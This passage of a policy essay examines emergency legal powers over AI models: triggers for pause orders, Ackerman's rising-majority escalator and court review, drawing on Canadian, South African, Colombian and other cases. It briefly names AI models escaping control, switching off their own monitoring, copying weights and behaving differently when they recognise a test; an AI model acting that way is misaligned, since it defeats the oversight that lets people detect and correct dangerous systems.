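|---|---|---|
| First order, covering one model for a few days | A preset action level, or one specific and credible report; a reason to think the order would reduce the danger | The developer; victims, cloud companies and researchers can also report |
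| Declaration | At least two sources that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason; written ranges for probability, loss and cost | The government, using the developer's records and its own tests |
| Renewal | Evidence gathered since the last decision that the danger persists and the measures are reducing it | The government; the company and its customers on costs |
| Termination | The conditions in the order, or the government's failure to justify renewal | The company shows that it has met the conditions; the government must accept or rebut |

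Action levels for a first order could include a model reaching the internet without permission, an unexplained copy of a model's weights, a model switching off its own monitoring, or a score above an agreed threshold on a dangerous-capability test. Developers and regulators would settle the list in advance and review it every year, as nuclear plants do. A report of an event not on the list could still justify an order if it were specific enough to check.

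The evidence for a first order can be fairly weak, because pausing one model for a few days does little harm and is easy to reverse. Gomez and colleagues recommend starting with a worst-case estimate and revising it as facts arrive. That is reasonable here if the order expires quickly. Otherwise the worst-case estimate may stay in place just because nobody revises it. The official should also have to check whether other available models pose the same danger, which in June might have taken only a few hours.

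Reporting has to be much faster than the Kill Switch Act's 15 days, since the whole Hugging Face intrusion lasted less than that. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, and that SB 53 allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline should start when any employee responsible for safety or security recognizes the event, so that a company cannot gain time by keeping its leaders uninformed. As in the EU code, a report should not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

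A declaration gives the government wider powers, so a single alarm should not be enough to trigger one. In the invented example, one alarm left the probability at 15%, and a second raised it to 77%, but only because the two tests' errors were unrelated. If the same company runs both tests with the same method, both may fail for the same reason. The victim's logs, a cloud company's records or tests by a government laboratory would be better second sources. If the danger is moving too fast to wait for a second source, officials can issue a first order and look for one while the order is in force.

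Renewal is harder to judge, because a quiet month may mean that the measures are working or that there was no danger. Officials therefore need evidence that would look different in each case, such as results from rerunning the original test in a secure environment or searching for copies of a missing model. They should also estimate e again, because if a thief already has a model's weights, suspending the developer's own copy may no longer prevent anything. They should weigh only the costs of continuing, since the country cannot recover what it has already spent.

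A pause order should end once the danger no longer justifies it. The company should not have to prove that the danger has gone, because no company could. In the example, a clean second test reduced the probability to 1.9%, just below the 2% needed for the pause. The company holds most of the evidence about its own repairs, so it should have to produce that evidence, and the order should lapse if the government does not respond in time.

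A clean test result is weaker evidence when the model can recognize that it is being tested. If the second test caught only half of dangerous models instead of 90%, a clean result would leave the probability at about 9%, and the pause should continue. Officials would then need evidence that does not depend on how the model behaves under observation, such as network records or proof that the developer has deleted every copy.

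## Should each renewal need a larger majority?

Under many laws, the evidence for renewing an emergency has to convince only the official who already holds the powers, or a simple majority of a legislature that the official's own party may control. A supermajority escalator raises the required majority with each renewal, so the government has to win more votes from outside its own ranks.

### Ackerman's escalator

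Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, developed the best-known version after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) assumed that terrorists would strike again from time to time and that no government could respond by carrying on as normal. He wanted to allow strong measures for a short period, chiefly detaining suspects on less evidence than the criminal law requires, and to make sure they ended.

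The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting, or two if it was not. The emergency would then lapse unless a simple majority approved it, and that approval would last two or three months. The next renewal would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. Each renewal would last two months. Legislators would vote on the emergency as a whole, and if the vote failed, all the powers would end.

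Ackerman wanted each renewal to need a larger majority mainly because he thought emergencies become normal. A majority that has voted for extraordinary powers once can keep doing so, until few people remember that the powers were meant to be exceptional. A rising threshold puts the emergency "on the path to extinction". He also thought the harm grew with time, since six months in detention disrupts a life far more than a week does.

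The escalator should also change how politicians behave before a larger majority is required. A president who will need the opposition's votes in four months has a reason to use the powers carefully now. The governing party can't easily campaign as the country's only protector if the emergency depends on its opponents' consent. Members who care about civil liberties can vote yes in the first weeks, when opposing the emergency would be futile and unpopular, and vote no later without looking weak.

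One drawback Ackerman saw is that an executive that needs its opponents' votes has more reason to hide its mistakes from them. He would therefore give opposition parties a majority of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing party would choose the least objectionable. The executive would have to give the committees all its documents immediately. The committees would report to the whole chamber before each vote, in secret session if necessary. After the emergency, an inquiry with an opposition majority would publish a report within a year.

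### The escalator in a chamber of 100

Suppose a president declares an AI emergency on 1 March 2027, while a chamber of 100 members is sitting. The first approval lasts two months, and all members take part in every vote.

| Vote due by | Yes votes needed | No votes that end the emergency | If renewed, lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 51 | 50 | 8 May |
| 8 May | 60 | 41 | 8 July |
| 8 July | 70 | 31 | 8 September |
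| 8 September, then every two months | 80 | 21 | 8 November, and so on |

A governing party with 55 seats could win the first vote alone. It would need five opposition votes in May, 15 in July and 25 in September, which is more than half of the opposition.

If nobody changed their mind, the number of supporters would determine how long an emergency could last under the escalator. An emergency with 55 supporters would end on 8 May, one with 65 on 8 July and one with 75 on 8 September. Only an emergency with at least 80 supporters could go on longer. Canada's House of Commons confirmed the 2022 emergency with 55% of the votes, a share too small to pass the first 60% step. In *This Is Not a War*, a reply to his critics, Ackerman (2004) predicted that the escalator would end emergencies within six or eight months except in the most awful circumstances.

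A drafter has to specify whether the percentages refer to votes cast or to all members. In February 2016 France's National Assembly renewed the emergency that followed the Paris attacks by 212 votes to 31. That was 87% of the votes cast but 37% of the Assembly's 577 members. The renewal would have passed every step of Ackerman's escalator if the percentages referred to votes cast, but would have failed to reach even a simple majority if they referred to all members.

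The threshold would fall as gradually as it rose. If the September vote in the example failed, a new emergency would need 80 votes until 8 November, 70 until 8 January 2028 and 60 until 8 March. Without this rule, a president could let an emergency lapse, declare it again the next day and need only 51 votes again.

### South Africa's milder version

South Africa's 1996 constitution contains what Ackerman called the first escalator in any constitution. The country had lived under long states of emergency in the last years of apartheid. Under section 37, a state of emergency lasts no more than 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which it can do for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60%. Both thresholds are shares of all members, not of votes cast, so staying away has the same effect as voting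 no.

Ackerman welcomed the rule but doubted that a single step was enough in a country where one party regularly won large majorities. The African National Congress (ANC) had won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999. Renewal at 60 percent took 240 votes, so the ANC could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any other party.

South Africa has never tested the rule, because no government has declared a state of emergency under section 37. When Covid arrived, the government declared a "state of disaster" on 15 March 2020 under an ordinary law, the Disaster Management Act of 2002. The Act lets a minister extend a state of disaster one month at a time by publishing a notice, with no vote in parliament. The government used the Act to confine people to their homes and ban the sale of alcohol and tobacco. The state of disaster lasted until April 2022.

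Section 37 would have required about seven renewals over the same period, each with a 60% majority. The ANC then had 230 seats, so it would have needed ten votes from other parties each time. The government may have chosen the Act for reasons other than avoiding those votes, since the Act was written for disasters such as epidemics and a state of emergency would have let the government suspend more rights. But the constitution's rising majority requirement did nothing to limit two years of restrictions, because a law with weaker limits was available.

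### Does the escalator suit the danger?

Laurence Tribe of Harvard and Patrick Gudridge of the University of Miami criticized Ackerman's proposal soon after it appeared. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), they argued that preventing attacks depends mostly on unglamorous, continuous work, such as collecting and sharing information, which needs limited but lasting powers. They thought Ackerman's emergency regime was "broad where it needs to be narrow" and ended too soon to help.

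Ackerman answered that the weeks after an attack are different because the security services are confused, a competent group may have planned a second strike before the first, and a brief period of wide powers may catch some of the plotters. That is a fair defense of broad powers for a short, acute danger, but it does not apply to a danger that needs modest powers for years, which better describes several AI emergencies.

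Tribe and Gudridge also warned that after a few false alarms, the public might treat each new declaration as political theater. An escalator would make this worse for AI if early declarations rested on unreliable tests, because members who had seen several false alarms would find it easier to vote no in a real emergency.

They also worried that the votes themselves would distort judgment. They drew on work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found that like-minded groups tend to move toward more extreme versions of their views, and that people often keep doubts to themselves when everyone around them seems to agree. Repeated votes and supermajority rules might strengthen both effects, leading waverers to join the majority instead of checking it.

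Ackerman replied that this evidence came mainly from juries, whose members are new to making such decisions, while legislators spend their careers resisting pressure from one group or another. He also pointed out that nobody thinks the two-thirds rule for overriding a president's veto makes overrides more common. His reply is convincing. Polarization would defeat the escalator only if it added another 10 percent of members to the majority at each step. In a legislature with two hostile parties, the opposition is more likely to withhold its votes whatever the evidence.

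### Can the government go around it?

David Cole, another law professor, raised two practical objections, which Ackerman quotes and answers. One is that a president with stronger powers under other laws will never bother to declare an emergency. Ackerman agreed and proposed repealing enough of those laws that the president would have significantly less power outside an emergency than during one. South Africa's experience supports Cole's objection, as does the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which needed no emergency declaration.

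Cole also objected that different powers need different time limits. Ackerman accepted that this might be true in the abstract. A checkpoint system around the nation's reservoirs, for example, could be expensive to build and wasteful to abandon after two months. But he still wanted a single vote on everything. If legislators could extend some powers and end others in separate votes, the public would lose track of who was responsible, and agencies could lobby quietly to keep the powers they liked.

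Both men have a point. A long list of separate votes would blur responsibility, but a single vote on everything forces a legislator who wants to keep a useful, limited power to keep a dangerous one too. Dividing the powers into two groups in the law beforehand would avoid most of the confusion.

### Can a legislature bind itself?

The most damaging objection came from Adrian Vermeule of Harvard, who argued in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006) that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy. Posner and Vermeule apply the argument to the escalator in *Inside or Outside the System?*. Ackerman fears that presidents will exploit emergencies to get sweeping new powers from panicky legislators. But those legislators could repeal the escalator by a simple majority, and the president would have every reason to denounce it as a legal technicality endangering the country.

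Ackerman had already conceded part of this, writing that a majority might repeal the law in a panic or pass a "supplementary" law to get around it. He hoped that the public debate over adopting the escalator would make such moves look shameful, and that courts would examine any new emergency powers more strictly.

The argument from panic is weaker than it looks, because a frightened chamber can approve the emergency with 51 votes out of 100 and has no need to repeal the escalator. The threshold starts to matter two months later and becomes hard to meet after four or six months, when tempers have probably cooled.

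Vermeule's objection is stronger when the majority is determined. Suppose 55 members still want the emergency in July, when renewal needs 70. They can change the law with 51 votes and then renew the emergency with whatever majority they choose to require. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) notes that American courts start from the principle that one legislature cannot bind the next, but argues that the principle is mistaken. Changing the law would still be slow and public, and in the United States the change would have to pass both houses. That might deter a majority only mildly attached to the emergency.

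A step on an escalator is only as secure as the rule for changing it. As long as the US Senate keeps its filibuster, which lets 41 senators block most bills, repealing a step set by federal statute needs 60 Senate votes in practice. A 60% step would therefore be fairly secure, but 60 senators, with the House and the president on their side, could get around a step at 70% or 80%.

South Africa's rule is better protected. Changing section 37 takes two-thirds of the National Assembly and the support of at least six of the nine provinces, which is always harder to get than 60% for a renewal. If South Africa added Ackerman's 80% step, a government with two-thirds of the Assembly and enough provinces might find it easier to amend the constitution than to renew the emergency. Ackerman did not expect Americans to amend their Constitution for his plan, so he proposed a statute, and Vermeule's objection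 is strongest against statutes.

### Dangers that do not fade

Ackerman designed the escalator for temporary shocks. He expected an 80% majority to hold only if terrorists kept striking with devastating effect, and new attacks would then keep the danger in legislators' minds. After the theft of an AI model, there may be no such reminders, because the thief can work on the weights for a year without any visible attack. The danger in month nine may be as great as in month one, or greater, but renewal would by then require an 80% majority instead of a simple one.

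Ackerman criticized Poland's constitution for a similar fault. It limits emergencies to 90 days, with one 60-day extension, after which they end "regardless of real-world conditions". He thought this gap between law and reality encouraged governments to break the law. His own escalator creates the same gap when a danger neither grows nor fades, though more slowly, and it lets an emergency continue if nearly everyone supports it.

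The escalator also fits awkwardly with weighing a danger against the cost of a measure. If the probability of harm, the losses it would cause and the monthly cost of a pause all stay the same, a pause worth ordering in March is worth continuing in September. The rising threshold makes sense only as protection against the risk that the government will abuse its powers or get used to them. That risk is much smaller when the government has only told one company to keep one model switched off.

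The second problem is that a small minority could end an emergency. At the 80% stage, 88 of the 435 members of the US House of Representatives could do so, as could 21 senators. Ackerman wanted a minority to have this power because the emergencies he had in mind would fall hardest on people with little influence, such as immigrants detained by mistake. But an AI emergency order could fall on a developer as wealthy as Anthropic. A company that wanted the order lifted would have to win over 21 senators instead of 50, and would probably start with those from states with many data centers.

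Ackerman used a scorecard by the American Civil Liberties Union as evidence that enough members of Congress would resist a long emergency. On 15 votes in the Congress of 2001–2002, 115 representatives had sided with the organization at least 80% of the time, more than the 88 needed to block a renewal. But the same Congress had passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, by overwhelming margins. The scorecard therefore shows that these members existed, but not that they would act while the public was frightened. It also doesn't measure how members would vote on an AI emergency. A member might vote no out of concern for liberty, out of loyalty to an employer back home, or because of a campaign donation, and an outsider could not easily tell which.

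Public voting would limit what a blocking minority could do, because its members would take much of the blame if the model then caused a disaster. They could still bargain, offering their votes in return for spending or favors unrelated to the danger. But their veto would also protect a company from a president with a grudge, the motive critics suspected in June. An administration that wanted to keep a rival's product off the market for a year would have to persuade four-fifths of the chamber that its reason was genuine.

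### What legislators would know

Members cannot judge a renewal without evidence. Ackerman's committees would solve this problem for a terrorist emergency, because the police and intelligence services hold the records and the executive would have to hand them over. In an AI emergency, the developer may hold the important records, as was the case before the Hugging Face breach, when an opposition committee with every document the executive had would have found little.

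A committee for AI emergencies would therefore also need the developer's test results, access logs and incident reports, and staff who could interpret them. It should also hear from victims and cloud companies. Ackerman found only one constitution, Ethiopia's, that tried to deal with the control of information. It sets up an inquiry board for each emergency, which must give the legislature its views on any request for an extension.

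Bad information does more harm as the threshold rises, because fewer members have to be wrong to end a justified emergency. Half the chamber would have to misread the evidence in March, but only one member in five in September. That mistake is easy to make after several quiet months.

Ackerman's gradual return to the lower threshold creates another problem. Suppose an emergency over stolen weights lapses on 8 September, and an unrelated model escapes its developer's control in October. The government would need 80 votes to confirm a new emergency, even though nobody had yet considered the new danger. This could easily happen, since the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches came in consecutive months. A law could apply the higher threshold only to a new emergency over the same systems or the same incident. But the government would then have a reason to describe an old danger as a new one, so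 a court would need the power to check that claim.

### Changing the design for AI

The simplest change is to raise the threshold only for broad powers. Before any emergency, a law could divide the powers into two groups. Narrow powers would include suspending a named model, limiting who can use it and requiring tests. Renewing them would take a simple majority and fresh evidence. Broad powers would include suspending a whole class of models, taking over a company's systems and reserving access for the government. Renewing them would take a larger share of the vote each time.

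This would put the escalator where the danger of abuse is greatest. It also addresses one of Tribe and Gudridge's complaints. They noted that Ackerman did not settle what the emergency powers would be. If legislators listed the powers beforehand, they argued, the list might not suit the crisis, and if legislators waited, they would be choosing in a panic. Listing the powers beforehand is easier for AI than for terrorism, because most plausible AI emergencies call for some version of the same few measures. However, officials could stretch a narrow power into a broad one, for example by issuing 20 separate suspensions that together covered every leading model, so the law would have to count such orders together.

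Lawmakers could also stop raising the required majority at 60%, as South Africa does. A government with a modest majority would still need some opponents to agree, but ending the emergency would take 41 no votes out of 100, instead of the 21 needed under an 80% requirement. The 60% requirement is also harder to evade by changing the law, in both South Africa and the United States. But a party with more than 60% of the seats could renew the emergency forever. Where that is likely, a law could require some yes votes to come from outside the governing party, although party leaders might create a friendly splinter group to supply them.

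A more ambitious version would also require a vote on a bill to deal with the danger by ordinary law. In the 2027 example, the government would have to send the chamber this bill before the July vote, and the chamber would have to vote on it by 8 September. For a stolen model, the bill might fund defenses against the attacks the model makes possible and set permanent security rules for developers. Members who thought the danger was real but the emergency had gone on too long could then vote for the bill, instead of having to choose between keeping powers they distrust and leaving the danger with no response.

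The risk is that 51 members who cannot find 70 votes to renew emergency powers could make them permanent instead. As Vermeule's objection implies, they could do that under any escalator in an ordinary statute, but a duty to legislate would give them an occasion and an excuse. It would help if courts looked especially hard at extraordinary powers enacted during an emergency, as Ackerman suggests. A rule that the bill could not let the government operate a company's systems would also help, though a determined majority could repeal that too.

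An AI law also needs to say what happens after a renewal vote fails. Under Ackerman's proposal, judges go back to applying the normal rules to detainees when the emergency ends, and the chamber can approve a new emergency if the vote was a mistake. When an AI emergency ends, a developer whose model had been suspended could publish its weights within hours, and no later vote could undo that. The law could lift the other restrictions on the company at once but keep a ban on publishing the weights for another 60 days, which would give the government time to ask a court for a longer ban. A company that had never planned to publish the weights would lose little.

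## What can courts check, and how quickly?

A legislature can end an emergency for any reason, but a court can end one only if it is unlawful, and the judges must explain why. How closely they examine the emergency depends on what the challenger asks them to decide.

| Question for the court | What judges examine | Example from an AI order |
|---|---|---|
| Does an emergency exist? | Facts and forecasts | Has a model really escaped its developer's control? |
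| Did officials follow the procedure? | Dates, signatures, consultations | Did the Homeland Security Secretary consult the Commerce Secretary first? |
| Does the statute grant the power? | The wording of the law | Is a chat with a model an export? |
| Is the measure proportionate? | The danger, the harm the measure does, milder options | Would disabling one capability have been enough? |

Judges are most comfortable reviewing procedure and statutory wording, and they defer most on whether an emergency exists. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, American federal judges have interpreted ambiguous statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. Courts in Canada and Europe look closely at whether a measure is proportionate, while American courts usually ask only whether an agency acted arbitrarily.

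### Why judges defer on whether an emergency exists

Posner and Vermeule made the best-known case for courts deferring to the government in their 2007 book *Terror in the Balance*. They accept that governments make mistakes in emergencies, but doubt that judges would make fewer. In their view, officials have the intelligence reports and can change course in a day, while judges see a selection of the evidence months later and few of them know much about security. They also see little reason to think that officials panic more than judges do.

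Courts have their own reason to hold back when a crisis begins. Abiri and Guidi point out that the public wants decisive action then, so a court that gets in the way may damage its reputation and have less influence later, when its intervention matters more.

One argument against judicial deference is that it relies on the government being honest with the court. In 1944 the US Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that military necessity justified removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In 1983 a federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction for refusing to leave, because the government had withheld reports that contradicted the claim. Another argument, from David Cole, is that a ruling that comes too late for one emergency can still restrain officials in the next.

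Courts also have less reason to defer to officials' knowledge about AI than about terrorism, because the developer usually holds the best evidence about its own model and outsiders can often rerun a test. Officials would still know more about a suspected foreign spy, so deference makes more sense for the June 2026 suspicion about a China-linked group than for the jailbreak.

### Britain and South Korea

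After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if it could not deport them. Ministers first had to declare a public emergency "threatening the life of the nation", the test in the European Convention on Human Rights. The first detentions, mostly in London's Belmarsh prison, began in December 2001. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the government by eight to one on 16 December 2004.

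Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, which they regarded as mainly a political judgment. Only Lord Hoffmann held that there was none. The government lost on proportionality and discrimination, because it did not detain British suspects who posed a similar threat. If it could manage the danger from them without detention, it was hard to see why it needed to detain the foreign suspects.

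This reasoning would have applied well to the June order. Anthropic found that rival models could write the same exploit as Fable, and the government left those models on the market. A judge could have asked why the government treated them differently without knowing how a language model works.

The Belmarsh ruling did not free anyone, because British courts can declare an act of Parliament incompatible with human rights but cannot strike it down. The detainees waited until March 2005, when Parliament replaced detention with restrictions on where suspects could live and whom they could meet.

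South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled on whether there was an emergency. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly voted it down within hours and impeached him on 14 December. On 4 April 2025 the court removed him from office by eight votes to none. The constitution allows martial law in a war, an armed conflict or a similar national emergency. Yoon argued that the opposition had paralyzed the government with impeachments and budget cuts. The court answered that a president's belief in a crisis is not enough, and that ordinary political means could have dealt with these disputes. It also found that Yoon had neither let the cabinet deliberate properly nor formally notified the Assembly.

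This case was unusually easy because the facts were public, no secret intelligence was involved, and soldiers had entered the parliament building on live television. The court took four months to remove the president, which would have been too slow to stop him if the Assembly had failed to do so.

### Canada's nine-day emergency

Canada's government revoked its 2022 emergency after nine days, but the litigation is now in its fifth year. Protesters and civil liberties groups filed four cases between 17 and 23 February 2022. The government argued that the cases were moot, meaning that no live dispute remained, but Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court heard them anyway. In *Canadian Frontline Nurses v. Attorney General of Canada* (2024), he held that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's powers.

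In *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), decided on 16 January, three Federal Court of Appeal judges unanimously separated the decision to declare an emergency from the legal conditions for declaring one. Cabinet has wide discretion over the decision, but only once the conditions exist, and a court can check those objectively. One condition was reasonable grounds to believe in a threat involving serious violence. The judges found little evidence of such a threat apart from a cache of weapons that police had seized at one border crossing. They refused to count economic disruption as violence, since that could turn any blockade of a pipeline or railway into an emergency.

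Parliament had made this review possible through its choice of words. Under the War Measures Act, a proclamation was conclusive evidence that an emergency existed, so courts could not question it. The 1988 bill at first let cabinet act if it was "of the opinion" that there was an emergency, but members changed this to "reasonable grounds", partly so that people could sue. The AI Kill Switch Act would require only that the Homeland Security Secretary "determines that a covered incident has occurred". Adding "on reasonable grounds" would encourage courts to examine the evidence more closely.

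The Canadian judges also asked what the government had failed to find out. The national security service had advised that the Ottawa blockade did not meet the legal definition of a security threat. Cabinet could disagree, but the judges thought this advice deserved substantial weight. Officials asked for another assessment on the day of the declaration, but cabinet acted before anyone had prepared it. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) concludes that a government's failure to seek available evidence can count against it. The blog's author assisted one challenger's lawyers, but the ruling supports this reading. A court reviewing the June order the same way would have asked whether anyone in government had tried the jailbreak on rival models before Lutnick signed the letter.

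Mosley gave the government its best evidence when he admitted that he might have agreed to the declaration had he been at the cabinet table. The appeal judges answered that a judge's sympathy does not make a decision lawful. They were right, but a mandatory public inquiry had looked at the same events and concluded that the government met the "reasonable grounds" standard, which shows how uncertain that standard can be. *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the government now complains of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight". The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). A final answer will probably come more than five years after the emergency.

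### Tariffs under an American emergency law

President Trump declared one national emergency over illegal drugs in February 2025 and another over the trade deficit in April, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs on nearly every country. Small businesses and 12 states sued. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorize tariffs. The Act lets the president "regulate" imports, but the majority found no statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

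The government had argued that no court could review the declarations themselves. The justices did not have to settle that, because the tariffs were unlawful whether or not the emergencies were real. Challengers often prefer to argue that a statute does not grant the power claimed, because judges can then rule against a president without disputing the president's judgment of the danger.

Courts took a year to resolve the challenge to the tariffs, even though it raised a purely legal question. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their decisions during the appeals, so importers kept paying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). TLBlog's *Media Roundup* notes that estimates of the money collected range from over $130 billion to over $200 billion, and that the Supreme Court's ruling gave no guidance on refunds.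 The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that the administration imposed replacement tariffs under a different statute within hours. An official who loses in court over an AI order could do the same if another law offered a similar power.

The ruling would give an AI company only limited help. The Act also lets the president "block" and "prohibit" transactions, and the Court described these powers as tools for sanctioning foreigners and controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce. A ban on foreign access to a model fits those words much better than a tariff does. Chief Justice Roberts also argued, more usefully for the company, that Congress must speak clearly before a president can claim an unprecedented power of great economic importance, even under an emergency statute. That argument might have helped Anthropic, since Commerce had never used one of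 the provisions Lutnick cited, but only two other justices joined that part of the opinion.

### Colombia's automatic review

In most countries a court cannot examine an emergency until somebody sues, but Colombia's 1991 constitution requires the government to send every emergency decree with the force of law to the Constitutional Court the day after issuing it. If the government fails to do so, the court takes up the decree on its own initiative. The judges review the declaration and each measure that follows, asking whether the crisis is real, whether ordinary powers would have been enough and whether the measures are proportionate. In 2020 they reviewed more than 100 decrees on the pandemic.

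Recent rulings show that the court is willing to reject the government's account. In July 2023 President Gustavo Petro's government declared an emergency in La Guajira, a poor desert region short of food and water. Three months later the court accepted that conditions were grave but struck down the declaration, because the government had not shown that its ordinary powers were inadequate. It let measures on the water shortage continue for up to a year.

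In January 2025 Colombia's government declared an emergency in Catatumbo, where fighting between armed groups had driven tens of thousands of people from their homes. In late April the Constitutional Court upheld the declaration as far as it concerned the sudden violence, but struck down the parts based on long-standing problems such as coca growing, which it said the government should have handled through ordinary law. The same distinction would help with AI, where a government could use one sudden incident to justify emergency powers over long-standing problems.

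Both rulings took about three months, by which time the declared emergencies had ended. On 22 December 2025, after Congress rejected a tax bill, the government declared an economic emergency to raise the money by decree. The court moved faster this time, suspending the declaration on 29 January 2026 while it worked on a final ruling. The emergency's 30 days had already passed, but without the suspension, taxes decreed during it would have stayed in force.

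| Emergency or measure | Time until the ruling | Was it still in force? |
|---|---|---|
| British detentions | Three years | Yes |
| Canadian emergency | 23 months to the first ruling | No, it lasted nine days |
| American tariffs | Just over a year for the drug tariffs | Yes |
| South Korean martial law | Four months | No, it lasted hours |
| La Guajira and Catatumbo | Three months each | Declarations had expired |
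| Colombian economic emergency | 38 days to a suspension | Declaration had expired, taxes had not |

The June restriction on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so it would have ended before any of these courts ruled.

Automatic review can begin before people have found lawyers and money, and it protects those who are too poor or frightened to sue. But judges may have to rule without hearing from anyone who would know if the government's facts are wrong. American federal courts can decide only real disputes between opposing parties, so Congress could not simply copy Colombia's system. It could instead make an emergency order lapse unless the government applies to a court to confirm it, with the company as the opposing party.

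### A test based on consensus

The courts in these cases mostly assumed that an emergency measure should restore normal life and then end. Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, law professors at Berkeley, think judges need a different test for measures that change policy permanently. Governments already use emergencies to make such changes. During the pandemic, for example, the European Union used emergency powers to fund a large increase in its budget.

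*Emergency Powers for Good* (Chachko and Linos, 2024) proposes a test that keeps the familiar requirements of a severe crisis, an open procedure and time limits. In place of necessity and proportionality, it requires broad agreement across parties and institutions, and it bars measures that unfairly burden vulnerable groups, even indirectly. President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes because the incoming president and the Democratic leaders of both chambers supported it. President Trump's border wall and President Biden's cancellation of student debt fail.

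Kevin Schmidt and Thomas Kimbrell of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns for limited government, replied in November 2024 that a crisis creates a "mirage of consensus", because frightened people support measures they would normally resist and opponents keep quiet. In *Unlawful Actions for Good*, they also attack the car rescue, which the Senate had refused to fund. They argue that if the test can approve the rescue but reject a wall that Congress had also refused to fund, judges can make it mean what they like. They add that the constitution already has a way to measure consensus, which is to pass a law.

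In their response, *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos stress that a measure must meet both new requirements of their test, so unanimous support cannot save one that harms a vulnerable group. Time limits are meant to stop a consensus based on fear from lasting. They also say the test is for courts in stable democracies and adds to existing legal limits.

The critics have the better argument about the car rescue. Agreement between a departing president and the other party's leaders is weak evidence of consensus when the Senate has just voted no. The time limits are also a poor fit for measures meant to bring lasting change. But support from the president's opponents is still a useful thing to look for, because judges can observe it without assessing a secret danger.

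For AI, the test would mainly affect the broadest powers, such as a permanent government role in running a company. Courts should still review proportionality when the government orders a single model suspended, because the most useful question they can ask there is whether a milder measure would have worked. The protection for vulnerable groups would do little for a developer the government disliked. Requiring consensus would protect the developer better, since a president pursuing a grudge would need the opposition's help.

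### What happens when a company challenges an AI order

If the June restriction had been an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, the 60-day window for challenging it in court would have closed on 11 August, six weeks after the restriction ended. A company could file on the first day, but the court would have no deadline for ruling.

Asking the secretary to reconsider first could delay the company's lawsuit, because the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that would hear the case, normally makes a party wait for the agency's answer before suing. If both sides used all the time the bill gives them, the company could be a week into a shutdown before it reached a judge. It would do better to go straight to court unless it had good reason to expect the secretary to change the decision.

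Under the July draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, neither a petition to the secretary nor a court filing would automatically pause the order. Judges could probably suspend it under their general powers if the company seemed likely to win, faced irreparable harm and could show that a suspension would not endanger the public. But few would risk doing so in the first days if the government claimed that a model was out of control.

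Judges can move quickly when there is a fixed deadline, as they did in the TikTok case. In May 2024 TikTok and its Chinese owner asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down a law that would ban the app from 19 January 2025 unless the owner sold it. The court expedited the case and ruled in December. The Supreme Court then decided it on 17 January, a week after hearing arguments.

The government filed secret evidence in that case that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but the Supreme Court based its decision on the public record alone. That was fairer to TikTok, but it might not be possible in a case that depends on how officials learned of a theft. The Kill Switch Act has no procedure for secret evidence. The FRONTIER Act would at least give the company the government's information at its hearing.

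An order that ends early may also go unreviewed, because American federal courts dismiss moot cases. They make an exception for disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to happen again to the same party. An 18-day order is short enough, and Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement, so Anthropic would have had a reasonable argument for a ruling. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in June, would find it harder to show that it expected to be cut off again. Canadian judges have more freedom to hear a moot case, as Mosley did.

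Customers would be worse off under the Kill Switch Act, because only the company that receives the order has a right to this review. Suing over an export control is difficult for everyone. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions from the general law under which people sue federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. This may be why Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers, rather than that it was a poor decision.

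### Faster and better-informed review

French courts can act within days. An administrative judge is supposed to rule within 48 hours on an urgent claim that the government is seriously and plainly violating a basic freedom. On 18 May 2020, France's highest administrative court used this procedure to order the government to replace its total ban on gatherings for worship within eight days.

An AI law could combine this speed with an automatic start. The timetable below is a proposal.

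| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Officials issue the order and the company obeys it |
| 2 | The government files its reasons and all its evidence with one designated court, or the order lapses |
| 7 | The court decides whether officials followed the procedure, whether the statute covers the order and whether the evidence could support it |
| 14 | The court decides whether the measure is proportionate and can narrow it |

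In June the court would have ruled on the order's legality by the 19th and on its proportionality by the 26th, the day Commerce first eased the restrictions. The requirement to file evidence by the 14th might have mattered even more, because Lutnick's letter contained no supporting facts.

If the court misses a deadline, a narrow suspension should continue, because releasing a dangerous model could do irreversible harm, but an order that gives the government control of a company's systems should lapse. The court should also be able to exempt some users, such as security teams that need the model for defense.

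A judge who has one week to review alarming secret evidence will usually side with the government, and the ruling may make a weak order look sound. A judge who upholds the order at that stage should therefore find only that the evidence could justify it, and decide later whether it does. This follows Abiri and Guidi's advice that scrutiny should increase as a crisis goes on.

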